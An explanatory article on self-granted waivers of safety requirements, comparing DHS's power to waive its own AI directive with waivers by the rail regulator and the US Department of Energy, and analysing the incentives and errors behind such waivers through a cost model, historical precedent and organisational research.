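# Self-granted waivers of safety requirements

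## What a self-granted waiver is

A self-granted waiver is an organisation's decision to excuse its own operations from a safety requirement, meaning a rule, order or published commitment about what people must or must not do to keep an activity safe. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave itself a broad power to do this in September 2026, when a revised directive on its own use of artificial intelligence took effect. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the department's Chief AI Officer, who promotes AI use at DHS and oversees compliance with its AI rules, may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions on certain uses, as long as the waiver complies with law, regulation and government-wide policy. One of those prohibitions covers improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland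 Security's updated AI policy*.

### Three roles

Somebody writes a safety requirement, somebody runs the operation that has to meet it, and somebody decides whether to excuse the operation in a particular case. The official or office that makes that decision is the waiver authority. In most regulated industries, the operator and the waiver authority are different organisations. A recent example is the decision letter that the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the US rail safety regulator, sent to the railroads' trade association that December (docket FRA-2025-0059).

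| Role | Ordinary waiver: track inspection | Self-granted waiver: DHS's AI directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the requirement | Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | DHS |
| Operates under it | Railroads | DHS |
| Decides on exceptions | FRA's Railroad Safety Board | DHS's Chief AI Officer |

A waiver is ordinary if the operator has to ask someone else for it, even when the same body writes the rule and grants the waiver, as the FRA does. An agency that excuses itself from a rule has therefore granted itself a waiver, even if another office wrote the rule.

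The railroads had to request a waiver of federal track inspection rules rather than grant one themselves. The rules generally require a visual inspection of track twice a week, plus a run over each main track every two weeks. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR) petitioned to cut the visual inspections to two a month and the runs to one a month. In exchange it offered monthly checks with a track geometry measurement system, which uses equipment on rail vehicles to measure features such as the gauge and alignment of the rails. A substitute protection like this is called a compensatory measure when the waiver authority requires it as a condition of the waiver.

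After a 60-day comment period and 34 public comments, the FRA's board granted part of the request. Railroads may drop to one visual inspection a week but must keep the fortnightly runs. The monthly geometry checks must find no more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles, counting flaws that force trains down at least one speed class, and no more than 0.1 per 100 miles that force them down two or more. A railroad that exceeds either limit returns to the full inspection schedule the following week. The AAR had proposed requiring this only after a railroad missed the targets for two consecutive months, but the FRA refused, judging that this did too little about the risk of derailment. Railroads must report every month, and the FRA publishes the reports with its own analysis. The waiver lapses after five years, and the FRA can rescind it sooner.

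The FRA's decision may still have been wrong. Labour unions and elected officials opposed the petition, while the chairman of the House transportation committee wrote in support of it. Ordinary waivers can also lack an expiry date, like the one from the 1970s that the Long Island Rail Road still works under. But the railroads had to persuade an agency that could refuse them, and in 2022 it had refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern.

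DHS requires the same arrangement when the operator is another agency. In July 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek from their systems. An agency that wants an exception must request it in writing, justify it and describe what else it will do to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, then approves or denies the request in writing, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* explained.

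### Waivers and their neighbours

A waiver is only one of the ways an operation can avoid a requirement, and the names for these ways are used inconsistently. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, acknowledged in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies use "waiver" and "exemption" in various senses. ACUS itself used "waiver" where Congress had expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" where the authority was only implicit. That distinction matters in court, but other distinctions are more useful for comparing what organisations do.

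| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | A recorded decision that an operation need not meet a requirement, still in force, in a particular case | Railroads skip one of two weekly visual inspections |
| Exemption | A standing exclusion, so that the requirement never reaches a certain class | DHS's AI directive leaves out the department's Office of Inspector General |
| Variance | Permission to achieve a requirement's purpose by another method | An employer uses its own machine guard after showing the workplace-safety regulator that it protects workers equally well |
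| Non-enforcement | The violation stands, and the enforcer chooses not to act on it | Inspectors find too few fire detectors at a nuclear plant and write no violation |
| Reclassification | A decision that an activity falls outside the category to which the requirement applies | DHS declines to class an AI tool as high-risk because a human reviews its output |
| Rewriting | A change to the requirement, so that an activity that would have broken it now complies | DHS changes which uses of AI trigger mandatory human oversight |

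The lines blur in places. The FRA's track waiver, with its monthly geometry checks, has a good deal of the variance in it.

For someone outside the organisation, the routes differ largely in the record they leave. An exemption is written into the rule, so anyone who can get the rule can read it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration publishes the variances it grants to employers. A waiver leaves a decision with reasons, but that record may not be public. ACUS recommended that agencies explain individual waivers in writing and publish the explanations as far as practicable, and the FRA's docket easily meets that standard. DHS's CAIO must also document the reasons for an exception, but Wilkinson quoted a critic who pointed out that the CAIO need not notify Congress or the public.

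Rewriting a requirement leaves two versions that can be compared. DHS used to require human oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final agency decisions. It now requires oversight of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy or health and safety. MeriTalk could report the change because both versions were available. Comparing them doesn't show which operations, if any, the new wording freed from the requirement. A use covered only by the old wording needs no waiver, and nobody has to record that the requirement no longer applies to it.

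Non-enforcement can leave even less. In 2011 ProPublica found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was routinely passing over fire-safety violations at nearly half of the 104 commercial reactors in the United States. Companies had signed up to study their plants and write new fire plans, and in the meantime inspectors cited only the most dangerous hazards. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, defended the policy: before letting a violation go, inspectors made sure that the risk was low and that the company planned a repair or had interim protection in place. No outsider could test that claim. When ProPublica asked for a list of the gaps, the NRC had none, because each plant kept its own and the plants' lists were not public. At the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, inspectors had noted in 2007 that one area had too few fire detectors and too little fire suppression. They wrote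 no violation. A high-voltage cable blew up in that area in 2010. (ProPublica's word for all this was "waiving", which shows how loose the vocabulary is.)

Reclassification is the hardest to see because it leaves no exception to record. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objected that DHS avoids the high-risk label for AI tools by arguing, fallaciously in her view, that a person reviews what they produce. Froude works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward and was writing an opinion piece, so hers is one side of the argument. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported a similar case. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human-resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that calls for closer risk management.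 Either judgement may be correct, but an outsider can contest it only if the organisation publishes its classifications and its reasons for them.

### The suspending and dispensing powers

Three centuries before any of these agencies existed, the English Crown claimed two powers to set statutes aside. The dispensing power excused particular people from a statute that still bound everyone else, which makes a dispensation a waiver in the sense used above. An encyclopedia entry on the *dispensing power* traces it to medieval monarchs. The suspending power stopped a law from operating at all, which was closer to repealing it without the legislature.

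In 1672, Charles II issued a Declaration of Indulgence that suspended the penal laws against religious dissenters, but the House of Commons forced him to withdraw it. James II tried again in 1687 and prosecuted seven bishops who questioned his power to do so. Cannon, in *suspending power*, records that one judge, Sir John Powell, said, "if this be once allowed, there will need no Parliament," and that the bishops were acquitted.

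James had more success with dispensation, at first. The Test Act of 1673 required holders of public office to take oaths and subscribe a declaration that Catholics could not accept, and James excused Catholic army officers from it. In 1686 his side arranged a friendly lawsuit to test the practice. The plaintiff claimed £500 from Sir Edward Hales, an officer who had not taken the oaths, according to *Arguments upon Sir Edward Hale's Case, Baronet*, printed in 1689. James had already dismissed judges who would not promise to support him, and the court found for Hales. It held that the monarch could dispense with penal laws in individual cases where this was necessary, and was the sole judge of necessity, according to LawTeacher's *Godden v Hales*. The king, who ran the army, could therefore decide alone when to exempt its officers from the law.

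Parliament responded with the Bill of Rights of 1689, which treated the two powers differently. It declared the suspending power illegal when used without Parliament's consent, but condemned the dispensing power only "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late". A later clause made any dispensation from a statute void unless the statute itself allowed for one, so exceptions were still possible if the body that wrote the rule had provided for them.

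Similarly, US agencies today cannot waive legal requirements unless the law authorises it. The analogy with DHS is looser, because its directive is an internal policy, not a statute, and the CAIO cannot waive statutes. Still, the 1689 solution relied on the rule-writer and the beneficiary being different bodies. When DHS allows exceptions to its own directive, the same department is both, so the rule-writer's permission does not check the operator. Under the old distinction, a modern waiver is a dispensation if it covers a named use for a fixed period, but in practice a suspension if it covers every use and never expires.

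### Why allow waivers at all

Neither Parliament nor modern legislatures banned dispensations outright, and there is a good reason for that. People write general rules in advance for the cases they can foresee, and in some other case the rule will be pointless or make things worse.

When a truck breaks down, for example, US rules give the driver ten minutes to set out warning triangles or flares on the road, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do it. The federal trucking regulator therefore granted the developer Aurora a limited waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab, as the transport lawyer Matthew Leffler described in FreightWaves. Strictly applied, the rule would have kept the trucks off the road or required a person on board just to set out triangles. Emergencies are a harder case because they can make compliance impossible, and ACUS cites them among its reasons for having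 waivers.

Following a safety requirement can also be dangerous. The AAR argued that visual track inspections can injure the inspectors, so the rule puts some people at risk to protect others. If geometry equipment catches the same defects, a visual inspection is hard to defend because it adds only risk to the inspector. This is the best argument for waivers, and it deserves to be taken seriously even when the party making it stands to save money.

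It is also an argument about facts, which nobody had yet established in this case. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) replied that it needed data. A railroad that wants credit for fewer injuries has to link inspections to injuries among inspectors, and a fall in injuries among train crews will not count. The need for exceptions is a reason for somebody to have the power to grant them, but it doesn't settle who that should be. If the AAR had been able to decide its own petition on the terms it proposed, the minimum would now be two visual inspections a month, instead of the one a week that the FRA chose after looking at the same evidence.

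## How a waiver is requested, decided and recorded

The US Department of Energy (DOE) excuses its own nuclear sites from safety rules through a procedure in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 820, Subpart E. DOE calls the decision an exemption, but it is a waiver in the terms used above. The definition covers any "relief, waiver, or release", temporary or permanent, according to the copy of Part 820 in the legal database Lexaris.

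### Why the department regulates itself

Until the mid-1970s, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated the safety of both. Congress then split it up. The NRC took over licensing commercial reactors, while the weapons plants and laboratories passed to a body that soon became part of DOE. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a facility that a company runs for DOE under contract generally needs no NRC licence. DOE therefore writes the nuclear safety rules for these sites, and contractors do most of the work there.

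The Department of Energy (DOE) proposed the two central regulations in December 1991, according to its *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). Part 830 covers the management of nuclear safety, and Part 820 covers enforcement and exemptions. A companion regulation, Part 835, protects workers from radiation. DOE's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rulemaking to attach expiry dates to other regulations, excludes all three because they underlie the federal scheme that indemnifies contractors against nuclear accidents.

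DOE decides its contractors' requests for exemptions much as the railroads' regulator decides their petitions, but DOE also commissions the work and pays for it. If DOE refuses an exemption, its own procedure requires it either to make sure the contractor has the money to comply or to order the contractor to cut back or stop. An exemption counts as self-granted because it spares DOE that choice.

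### From request to final order

The regulation is short, and most of the detail is in the Department of Energy's *Processing Exemptions to Nuclear Safety Rules and Approval of Alternative Methods* (2009), a technical standard that DOE reaffirmed in 2015. The standard describes an acceptable way to follow the regulation and is mandatory only if a regulation or contract requires it.

Under the standard, a contractor sends its request to the manager of DOE's local field office. The request must identify the requirement, explain what complying would involve and what would happen as a result, and describe any substitute protection. If the relief is temporary, the request must also give the date when compliance will resume. DOE encourages contractors to discuss requests with officials before filing, so some requests that would have failed probably never enter the record.

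The field manager must forward the request within 14 days and say how soon DOE needs to decide it. A recommendation on the merits comes later. The final decision is due within 180 days, unless the deciding official explains a delay in writing.

Section 820.62 contains the legal criteria. In the text that CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations, carried in February 2026, the official must determine that the exemption:

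- "would be authorized by law";
- "would not present an undue risk" to the public, the environment or workers at the facility;
- "would be consistent with the safe operation of a DOE nuclear facility"; and
- "involves special circumstances".

The regulation lists six kinds of special circumstance, and any one is enough. The requirement may conflict with another one. It may fail to serve its purpose, or cost more than the safety improvement justifies. The situation may differ significantly from what the rule-writers had in mind, or from that of similar operators. The exemption may bring a health and safety benefit that makes up for any harm. The contractor may need time while working in good faith towards compliance. There may be "any other material circumstance not considered when the requirement was adopted", if an exemption would be in the public interest. DOE can skip the special-circumstances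 test, which is the fourth criterion, when a new rule has no phase-in period and the contractor has a plan to comply within two years.

In the risk analysis, the contractor compares the risk of going without the requirement with the risk of implementing it, and should count workers at neighbouring facilities among the people at risk. Neither the regulation nor the standard sets a number at which a risk becomes undue, so the analysis depends heavily on whoever evaluates it. The Federal Railroad Administration, by contrast, gave its railroads limits on defects per 100 miles.

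The "Secretarial Officer" who is "primarily responsible for the activity", typically an assistant secretary, decides whether to grant an exemption and may not delegate the decision. For Part 830, a Central Technical Authority, who oversees nuclear safety requirements for a branch of the department, must also agree and may insist on conditions. Exemptions from the radiation rules go instead to the head of DOE's environment, health and safety office, except at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Under the standard, the deputy administrator in charge of the programme decides radiation exemptions there, and no Central Technical Authority has to agree.

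The officer may limit how long the exemption lasts, require some alternative action, or demand partial compliance or a timetable for full compliance. None of these conditions is mandatory, so an exemption can be permanent and carry no compensatory measure.

The written decision must give reasons and show how the exemption meets the criteria. The officer files it with a docketing clerk, who keeps a docket of all such decisions. The requester may ask the Secretary of Energy to review the decision within 15 days, and the Secretary may also choose to review it in that time without a request. After that, the decision becomes final. Subpart E gives workers and neighbours no way to ask for a review, and it does not require DOE to notify them, invite comments or publish the decision.

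### The looser route for orders

DOE also governs its sites through orders, internal directives that apply to contractors when their contracts incorporate them. Waivers of these orders follow the Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024), known as Order 251.1E. For example, contractors use that process to seek relief from the emergency requirements in the Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026). Order 251.1E distinguishes exemptions from variances, which it calls equivalencies.

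| | Nuclear safety rules (Part 820, Subpart E) | Orders (Order 251.1E) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Safety analysis and quality assurance (Part 830), radiation protection (Part 835), DOE's compliance orders and a few smaller provisions | Departmental directives, such as the one on emergency management |
| Who grants | The Secretarial Officer responsible, who cannot delegate | The head of the organisation that wants relief, or a designee |
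| Test | Lawful, no undue risk, consistent with safe operation, special circumstances | Lawful, adequate protection, consistent with the directive's main purpose |
| End | Optional limit on duration | Requester gives a compliance date for an equivalency, but not for an exemption |
| Record | Written reasons in a docket | Sent to the directives office for "appropriate publication" |

The order drops the special-circumstances test, so an organisation can qualify without showing that its case is unusual. It also advises organisations to "make full use of exemptions and equivalencies, as appropriate, to avoid unnecessary burden". The office that wrote the directive has 15 working days to give advice, which the requester must address but need not follow. For directives on nuclear safety, a Central Technical Authority must still concur.

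The order's exemption route is looser than Subpart E's, but it has one restriction that Subpart E lacks. The head of an organisation may not exempt the organisation from a directive it wrote, and must ask an under secretary or the deputy secretary instead. The order also forbids using exemptions as a substitute for revising a directive. DOE had changed or cancelled about 58 directives by August 2026, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

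Some DOE rules have their own waiver clauses. The environment, health and safety office handles exemptions from the screening of people in sensitive nuclear jobs case by case. This procedure is in section 712.4 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Part 851, on worker safety, has a variance procedure.

### A waiver for reactor builders

In late 2025 the Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Nuclear Energy submitted a *Request for Variance to 10 CFR 851 Requirements* (2025) on behalf of twelve companies, including Oklo and Aalo Atomics, and others it had yet to name. An executive order had directed DOE to approve at least three pilot reactors, with the goal of a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. The under secretary apparently approved the variance on 5 January 2026, since the forms bear that date and DOE published the package as final.

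The variance lifts several requirements. DOE no longer has to approve each company's worker safety programme. The companies no longer have to follow exposure limits from a professional body of industrial hygienists, a respirator standard or parts of a welding standard, and a long appendix of detailed requirements becomes guidance. They must still follow standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which cover ordinary industry.

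DOE's reason was that the dropped standards are stricter than OSHA's and add needless work. The application's best example is the hygienists' cold limits, which call for warm-air jets, radiant heaters or similar protection if someone does fine work with bare hands for more than 10 to 20 minutes below 60.8°F (16°C). According to the application, such temperatures occur almost daily at Idaho National Laboratory, and local workers are used to them. That is a sensible reason for relief from the cold limits in Idaho, but it doesn't justify dropping limits on chemical exposure, or doing so at sites in Texas and South Carolina.

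Part 851 requires the applicant to show that workers will be as safe as they would be under the standard. The application listed nine benefits, among them flexibility, cost savings and "enhanced agility", but gave no figures on injuries or exposure. The director of the environment, health and safety office recommended approval on three conditions, all of which Part 851 already required: keep workers as safe as compliance would, tell them about the variance, and tell them that they may petition for a conference. The Office of Nuclear Energy, which had requested the variance, was to make sure the conditions were met.

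DOE called the variance permanent, but it lasts only until an amendment to Part 851 with the same content takes effect and makes the waiver unnecessary. If the amendment stalls, the waiver continues indefinitely.

Under the heading "sensitivities" in the file, the Office of Nuclear Energy warned the under secretary that some people might see the variance as a way around public comment on the amendment. The office answered that Part 851 allows variances and had itself gone through public comment. That defends having a variance procedure, but it doesn't address the objection to using the procedure to bring a pending rule into force early.

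### Six design choices

Six choices largely determine whether a waiver procedure restrains anyone: who signs, whether the signer is also responsible for the schedule, what the requester must prove, whether the waiver expires, whether anyone counts the waivers in force, and whether the public can see them. The federal procedure for waiving AI rules involves the same six choices.

Requiring a senior official's signature keeps waivers scarce, because few people can sign and their names go on the decision. Subpart E preserves this limit by banning delegation, while Order 251.1E removes it by allowing a designee to sign. The limit is also lost if the authority later passes to lower-ranking officials. DOE's reactor variance, itself a waiver, made later waivers easier to get by replacing the existing variance procedure for the companies it covers. Their further requests go to the head of a DOE field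 office, or to the employee who approves the facility's safety analysis, instead of an under secretary.

A signer's seniority is little protection if the signer has promised to deliver the project. Subpart E gives most decisions to the official responsible for the activity, and Part 851 gives them to the under secretary with "primary line management responsibility" for the contractor. This has some merit, because that official knows the operation and will be blamed for an accident. But the official may weigh a certain, visible delay more heavily than an accident that may never happen. The usual remedy is a second signature from someone without a deadline to meet, which works only if that person can refuse. On the reactor variance, the safety office could only recommend. The Office of Nuclear Energy had written to the under secretary on 10 December to urge approval, thirteen days before the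 safety office gave its opinion.

In 1996 DOE drafted a change that would have weakened what a requester must prove, by letting contractors replace the special-circumstances test with paperwork from a pilot method for choosing a site's safety standards. The general counsel of an independent oversight body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1996), objected that contractors would have a strong incentive to use the method to avoid the rules. A draft memo by the board's lawyers cited DOE's experience with non-nuclear energy rules, where generous exemptions had attracted more requests and may have led to a backlog and "rubber stamp" approvals, so that people in real hardship waited longer. That evidence came second-hand from a law review and did not concern safety, but the mechanism is plausible. The special-circumstances test remains in the current regulation, but an official can still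 satisfy it on paper by citing the catch-all sixth circumstance or by accepting a list of benefits as proof of safety.

An expiry date means that someone must justify a waiver again to keep it. DOE has had trouble keeping another kind of permission temporary. When a contractor discovers that a facility no longer matches its approved safety analysis, DOE may let it keep running for a limited period under a "justification for continued operation". The contractor still has a duty to comply, so this is not an exemption. In 2007 the safety board told DOE that sites were using these documents beyond their intended purpose. DOE responded with guidance that they should not normally outlast the next annual update of the safety analysis. In 2011 the DOE general counsel's *Interpretation Regarding Exemption Relief Pursuant to 10 C.F.R. Part 820* confirmed that Subpart E is the only way to exempt a contractor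 from the nuclear safety rules. A contractor who lets a temporary permission run on gets much of the benefit of a waiver without meeting the criteria for one.

Counting waivers matters because an official who weighs one tends to assume that every other protection is in place. The docket collects decisions, but Subpart E does not require anyone to total the exemptions still in force or to assess several at the same plant together. Under Order 251.1E, each organisation evaluates its own requests and reports the ones it approves. Unless somebody adds these up, it is hard to enforce the ban on using exemptions instead of revising a directive, because the sign that a directive needs revising is that many organisations have been exempted from it.

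Publication can fail because it is left to discretion, as with the "appropriate publication" of exemptions from orders, or because it comes too late. The Office of Nuclear Energy marked its December memo "official use only", and the decision was weeks old by the time outsiders could read the warning about public comment. Reports from outside the department could fill some of the gap, but they can also become unavailable. The Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* recounted that the safety board stopped posting many of its routine reports on DOE's nuclear sites while it worked with the department to review which documents were too sensitive to release.

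## Why a body is tempted to excuse itself

An organisation that grants itself a waiver keeps everything it saves by not complying, but it usually bears only part of the harm if there is an accident. This can produce bad waivers even if everyone involved is honest and judges the risk correctly. People also misjudge risk, and some common errors make waivers look safer than they are.

### A cost model

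The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Complying with a requirement costs an organisation *C*. A waiver saves that money but adds *p* to the probability of an accident. The accident would cause harm worth *L*, and the organisation would bear a share *s* of it through damaged property, compensation, lost funding and a worse reputation. Neighbours, customers or taxpayers would bear the rest.

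- Society gains from the waiver if *C* > *pL*.
- The organisation gains from the waiver if *C* > *psL*.

Suppose a safety requirement costs an organisation $2 million to meet, and waiving it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the organisation would bear only a tenth of it, or $1 million. On average, the waiver leaves the organisation $1 million better off and society as a whole $8 million worse off.

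With these risks, the two interests conflict whenever compliance costs between $1 million and $10 million. If it costs less, even a purely selfish organisation complies. If it costs more, an impartial authority would also grant the waiver, so letting the organisation decide does no harm.

The organisation also has too little reason to adopt compensatory measures. Suppose a measure costing $1 million would remove 95% of the added risk. Society would gain from a waiver that required the measure, because the net saving of $1 million exceeds the remaining expected harm of $500,000. But the measure reduces the organisation's own expected loss by only $950,000, less than the measure costs, so the organisation prefers a waiver without it.

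In real decisions, *C* can include a missed deadline or, for an AI developer, falling behind a competitor. The official who signs the waiver may bear an even smaller share of the harm than the organisation does, because a 1 in 1,000 accident will probably not happen during that official's time in the job.

Making the organisation pay for more of the harm would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't help if the organisation misjudged the probability. Even an organisation that bore the full $10 billion would grant this waiver if it believed the added risk was below 1 in 5,000.

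### Adding up small risks

Officials who judge waivers one at a time can accept a total risk that none of them would have approved. If each waiver adds an independent 0.05% chance of an accident, a hundred waivers add 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100, or about 4.9%. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, the expected loss is about $490 million. An organisation with a 1% limit on added risk would exceed it at the twenty-first waiver, though that waiver would seem as negligible as the first.

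The total can be far worse if the waived protections back each other up. Suppose a fire starts in a building where either the alarm or the sprinklers could prevent a disaster alone, and each fails independently one time in 100. With both in place, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. Waiving either one raises it to 1 in 100. If one official waives the alarm and another waives the sprinklers, disaster is certain, although each official counted an extra risk of only about 1%.

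### What a clean record proves

People also treat the absence of accidents as proof of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster of 1986. If the chance of loss is *q* on each flight and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *q*)^24, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 12%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only loss rates above about 12% a flight. Showing at the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a loss.

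Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a simple formula for such cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the upper limit on the risk at 3/*n* after *n* patients without an event. The shortcut is meant for samples above 30, but for 24 flights it gives 12.5%, close to the exact answer. The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. This matters for waivers too, because a record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety if nobody inspected for lesser damage.

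The 12% is an upper limit, and tests or engineering analysis may justify a much lower estimate. The confidence then comes from the tests and analysis, and the safe flights add little to it.

### How estimates drift without bad faith

Anyone can correct those errors with arithmetic. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a harder problem in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Competent people can follow the rules and still come to accept dangerous conditions as normal, which she called the normalization of deviance.

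Vaughan found that NASA's own rules permitted the actions that she and the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster had taken for violations. She had chosen the case as an example of organisational misconduct, when the accepted explanation was that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to schedule, had knowingly broken safety rules. Months into reading the evidence, she realised that she "had made a tremendous mistake", as she recalled in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

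She then used interviews and more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets, which sometimes came back damaged. Engineers at first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk. They analysed it, fixed what looked like a local cause, and used tests and calculations to satisfy themselves that the boosters could tolerate the problem. Then they officially declared the risk acceptable. The following flights would be free of damage, which seemed to confirm the judgement. When something new went wrong, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, so the standard could loosen a little each time without anyone deciding to accept the total change.

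In Vaughan's account, the engineers' working environment kept this going. They expected problems from a new, reusable design, so damage alone didn't alarm them. NASA also wanted them to control costs, keep to schedule and follow procedure, and following every procedure reassured them that their answer was right. People outside the group couldn't easily correct them because of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, which didn't require anyone to hide anything. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and senior managers and safety panels depended on each work group's own analysis of its part. The engineers had the temperature and booster damage data for all the launches but had never plotted one against the other. After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers did so and found a clear link.

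Vaughan presented this as an alternative to the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The cost model above assumes something similar. She cited the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who reviewed seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Heavier penalties should change the decisions of managers who calculate, but they do little to deter people who sincerely believe that an accident won't happen. Vaughan didn't oppose punishment, but she objected that it leaves the next person in the job under the same pressures.

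The two accounts can both be true. Vaughan found that cost and schedule pressure shaped the engineers' judgement before they consciously weighed anything, so a large saving may lower the estimate of risk. Her evidence comes mainly from one case, though, and by her own account the decisions about the boosters broke no rules. She suggested only that the same process may contribute to violations elsewhere. It seems likely to affect waivers, because each one follows the rules and gives the next requester a precedent to cite.

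### Public and private facilities compared

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether public bodies comply with safety and environmental rules as well as private firms do. They expected public bodies to do worse, for reasons that fit the cost model. Complying is harder for a public manager, who must win political support for the money to buy new equipment, while a private firm can often pass the cost on to its customers. A public body also has less to lose from a violation, because the public that the regulator serves ends up paying any fine, and the regulator can hardly close a town's only water supplier.

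Public bodies can also seek exemptions from the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, obtained one for its Tellico Dam after losing a series of administrative and court disputes over environmental law.

The study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act, using data from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. It also covered 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, using data from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of the utilities. The comparison adjusted for state, year, local incomes and demographics, and features of the facilities such as size.

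| Outcome | Public facilities, compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| "High-priority violator" of the Clean Air Act, typically for breaking pollution standards | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
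| Any sanction, for facilities violating the Clean Air Act | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine, for facilities violating the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement, for water utilities with violations | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. Public ownership raised the chance that a plant or hospital was out of compliance in a given year by about one percentage point, and it added about 0.02 health violations a year at a water utility. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air-pollution analysis to other kinds of facility, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to how much the facilities differed. Public hospitals and utilities may also work in harder conditions than the data capture, since they often serve people whom nobody else will serve.

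The study is indirect evidence about self-granted waivers. It counted violations and penalties, not waivers, and an outside regulator, either the Environmental Protection Agency or a state agency, enforced the rules in every case. Most of the public plants and utilities belonged to local governments. The study does suggest that public bodies have weaker reasons to comply even when somebody else enforces the rules, and it would be surprising if those reasons became stronger once a body could excuse itself. It can't show whether self-granted waivers are worse than ordinary ones, or by how much.

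### The case for judging one's own cause

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be judge in their own cause, would rule out self-granted waivers. Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, called the maxim a misleading half-truth in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), arguing that impartiality is one benefit among several and that the others sometimes matter more. He was writing about constitutions, courts and agencies, but his arguments also apply, with varying force, to safety waivers.

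**Sometimes no impartial judge exists.** Whoever makes the final decision also rules on the limits of their own power, and an independent body may depend on the people it is supposed to restrain. In 2011, for example, Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the commission that drew the state's electoral districts. This argument holds for a waiver if every available authority has a comparable stake in granting it, or answers to someone who does. For most safety requirements, though, a government can find someone who doesn't share the operator's budget or deadline.

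An outside authority has its own bias. It saves nothing from a waiver and may be blamed for an accident, so it may refuse waivers that would benefit society. But when an accident could be catastrophic, too much caution usually does less harm than too little, because in the cost model a wrongful refusal costs society at most *C*, while a wrongful waiver can cost far more if *L* is large.

**Impartial judges cost money.** Vermeule noted that players in local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees for every match would cost too much, and that self-serving calls increase as a match goes on. Cost is also a reason to let an operator decide its many minor waivers itself, provided that somebody counts them. This reasoning fails for high-stakes waivers. Stopping the waiver in the worked example would save society $8 million, so outside reviews costing $50,000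 each would pay for themselves if one in every 160 reviews stopped such a waiver.

**The operator usually knows more.** People with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it, so an impartial judge may know too little. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors and then rule on the same cases, partly because modern government depends on such arrangements. The operator's knowledge is a good argument for self-granted waivers when the risk depends on experience that is hard to write down, such as how an old plant behaves in cold weather. The argument is weaker for questions about totals and trends, where the people closest to the work may miss the pattern, as the engineers Vaughan studied did.

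Better knowledge also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In the worked example, the organisation knows the risk exactly and still prefers a waiver that harms society. An outside authority can use the operator's knowledge without letting the operator decide, as the Federal Railroad Administration did when it heard the railroads' case and set stricter terms than they had proposed. But the authority needs enough expertise and access to do its own analysis. NASA's reviewers outside the booster group could challenge only what the group showed them.

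**Outside control can threaten independence.** The framers of the US Constitution let Congress set its own members' pay because whoever paid the legislators might control them. A waiver authority could likewise demand unrelated concessions from an operator in exchange for a waiver. This is a serious objection to outside control if, for example, a court would need a legislature's permission to depart from a rule in order to keep working. An agency that runs a reactor rarely needs such independence from a safety regulator.

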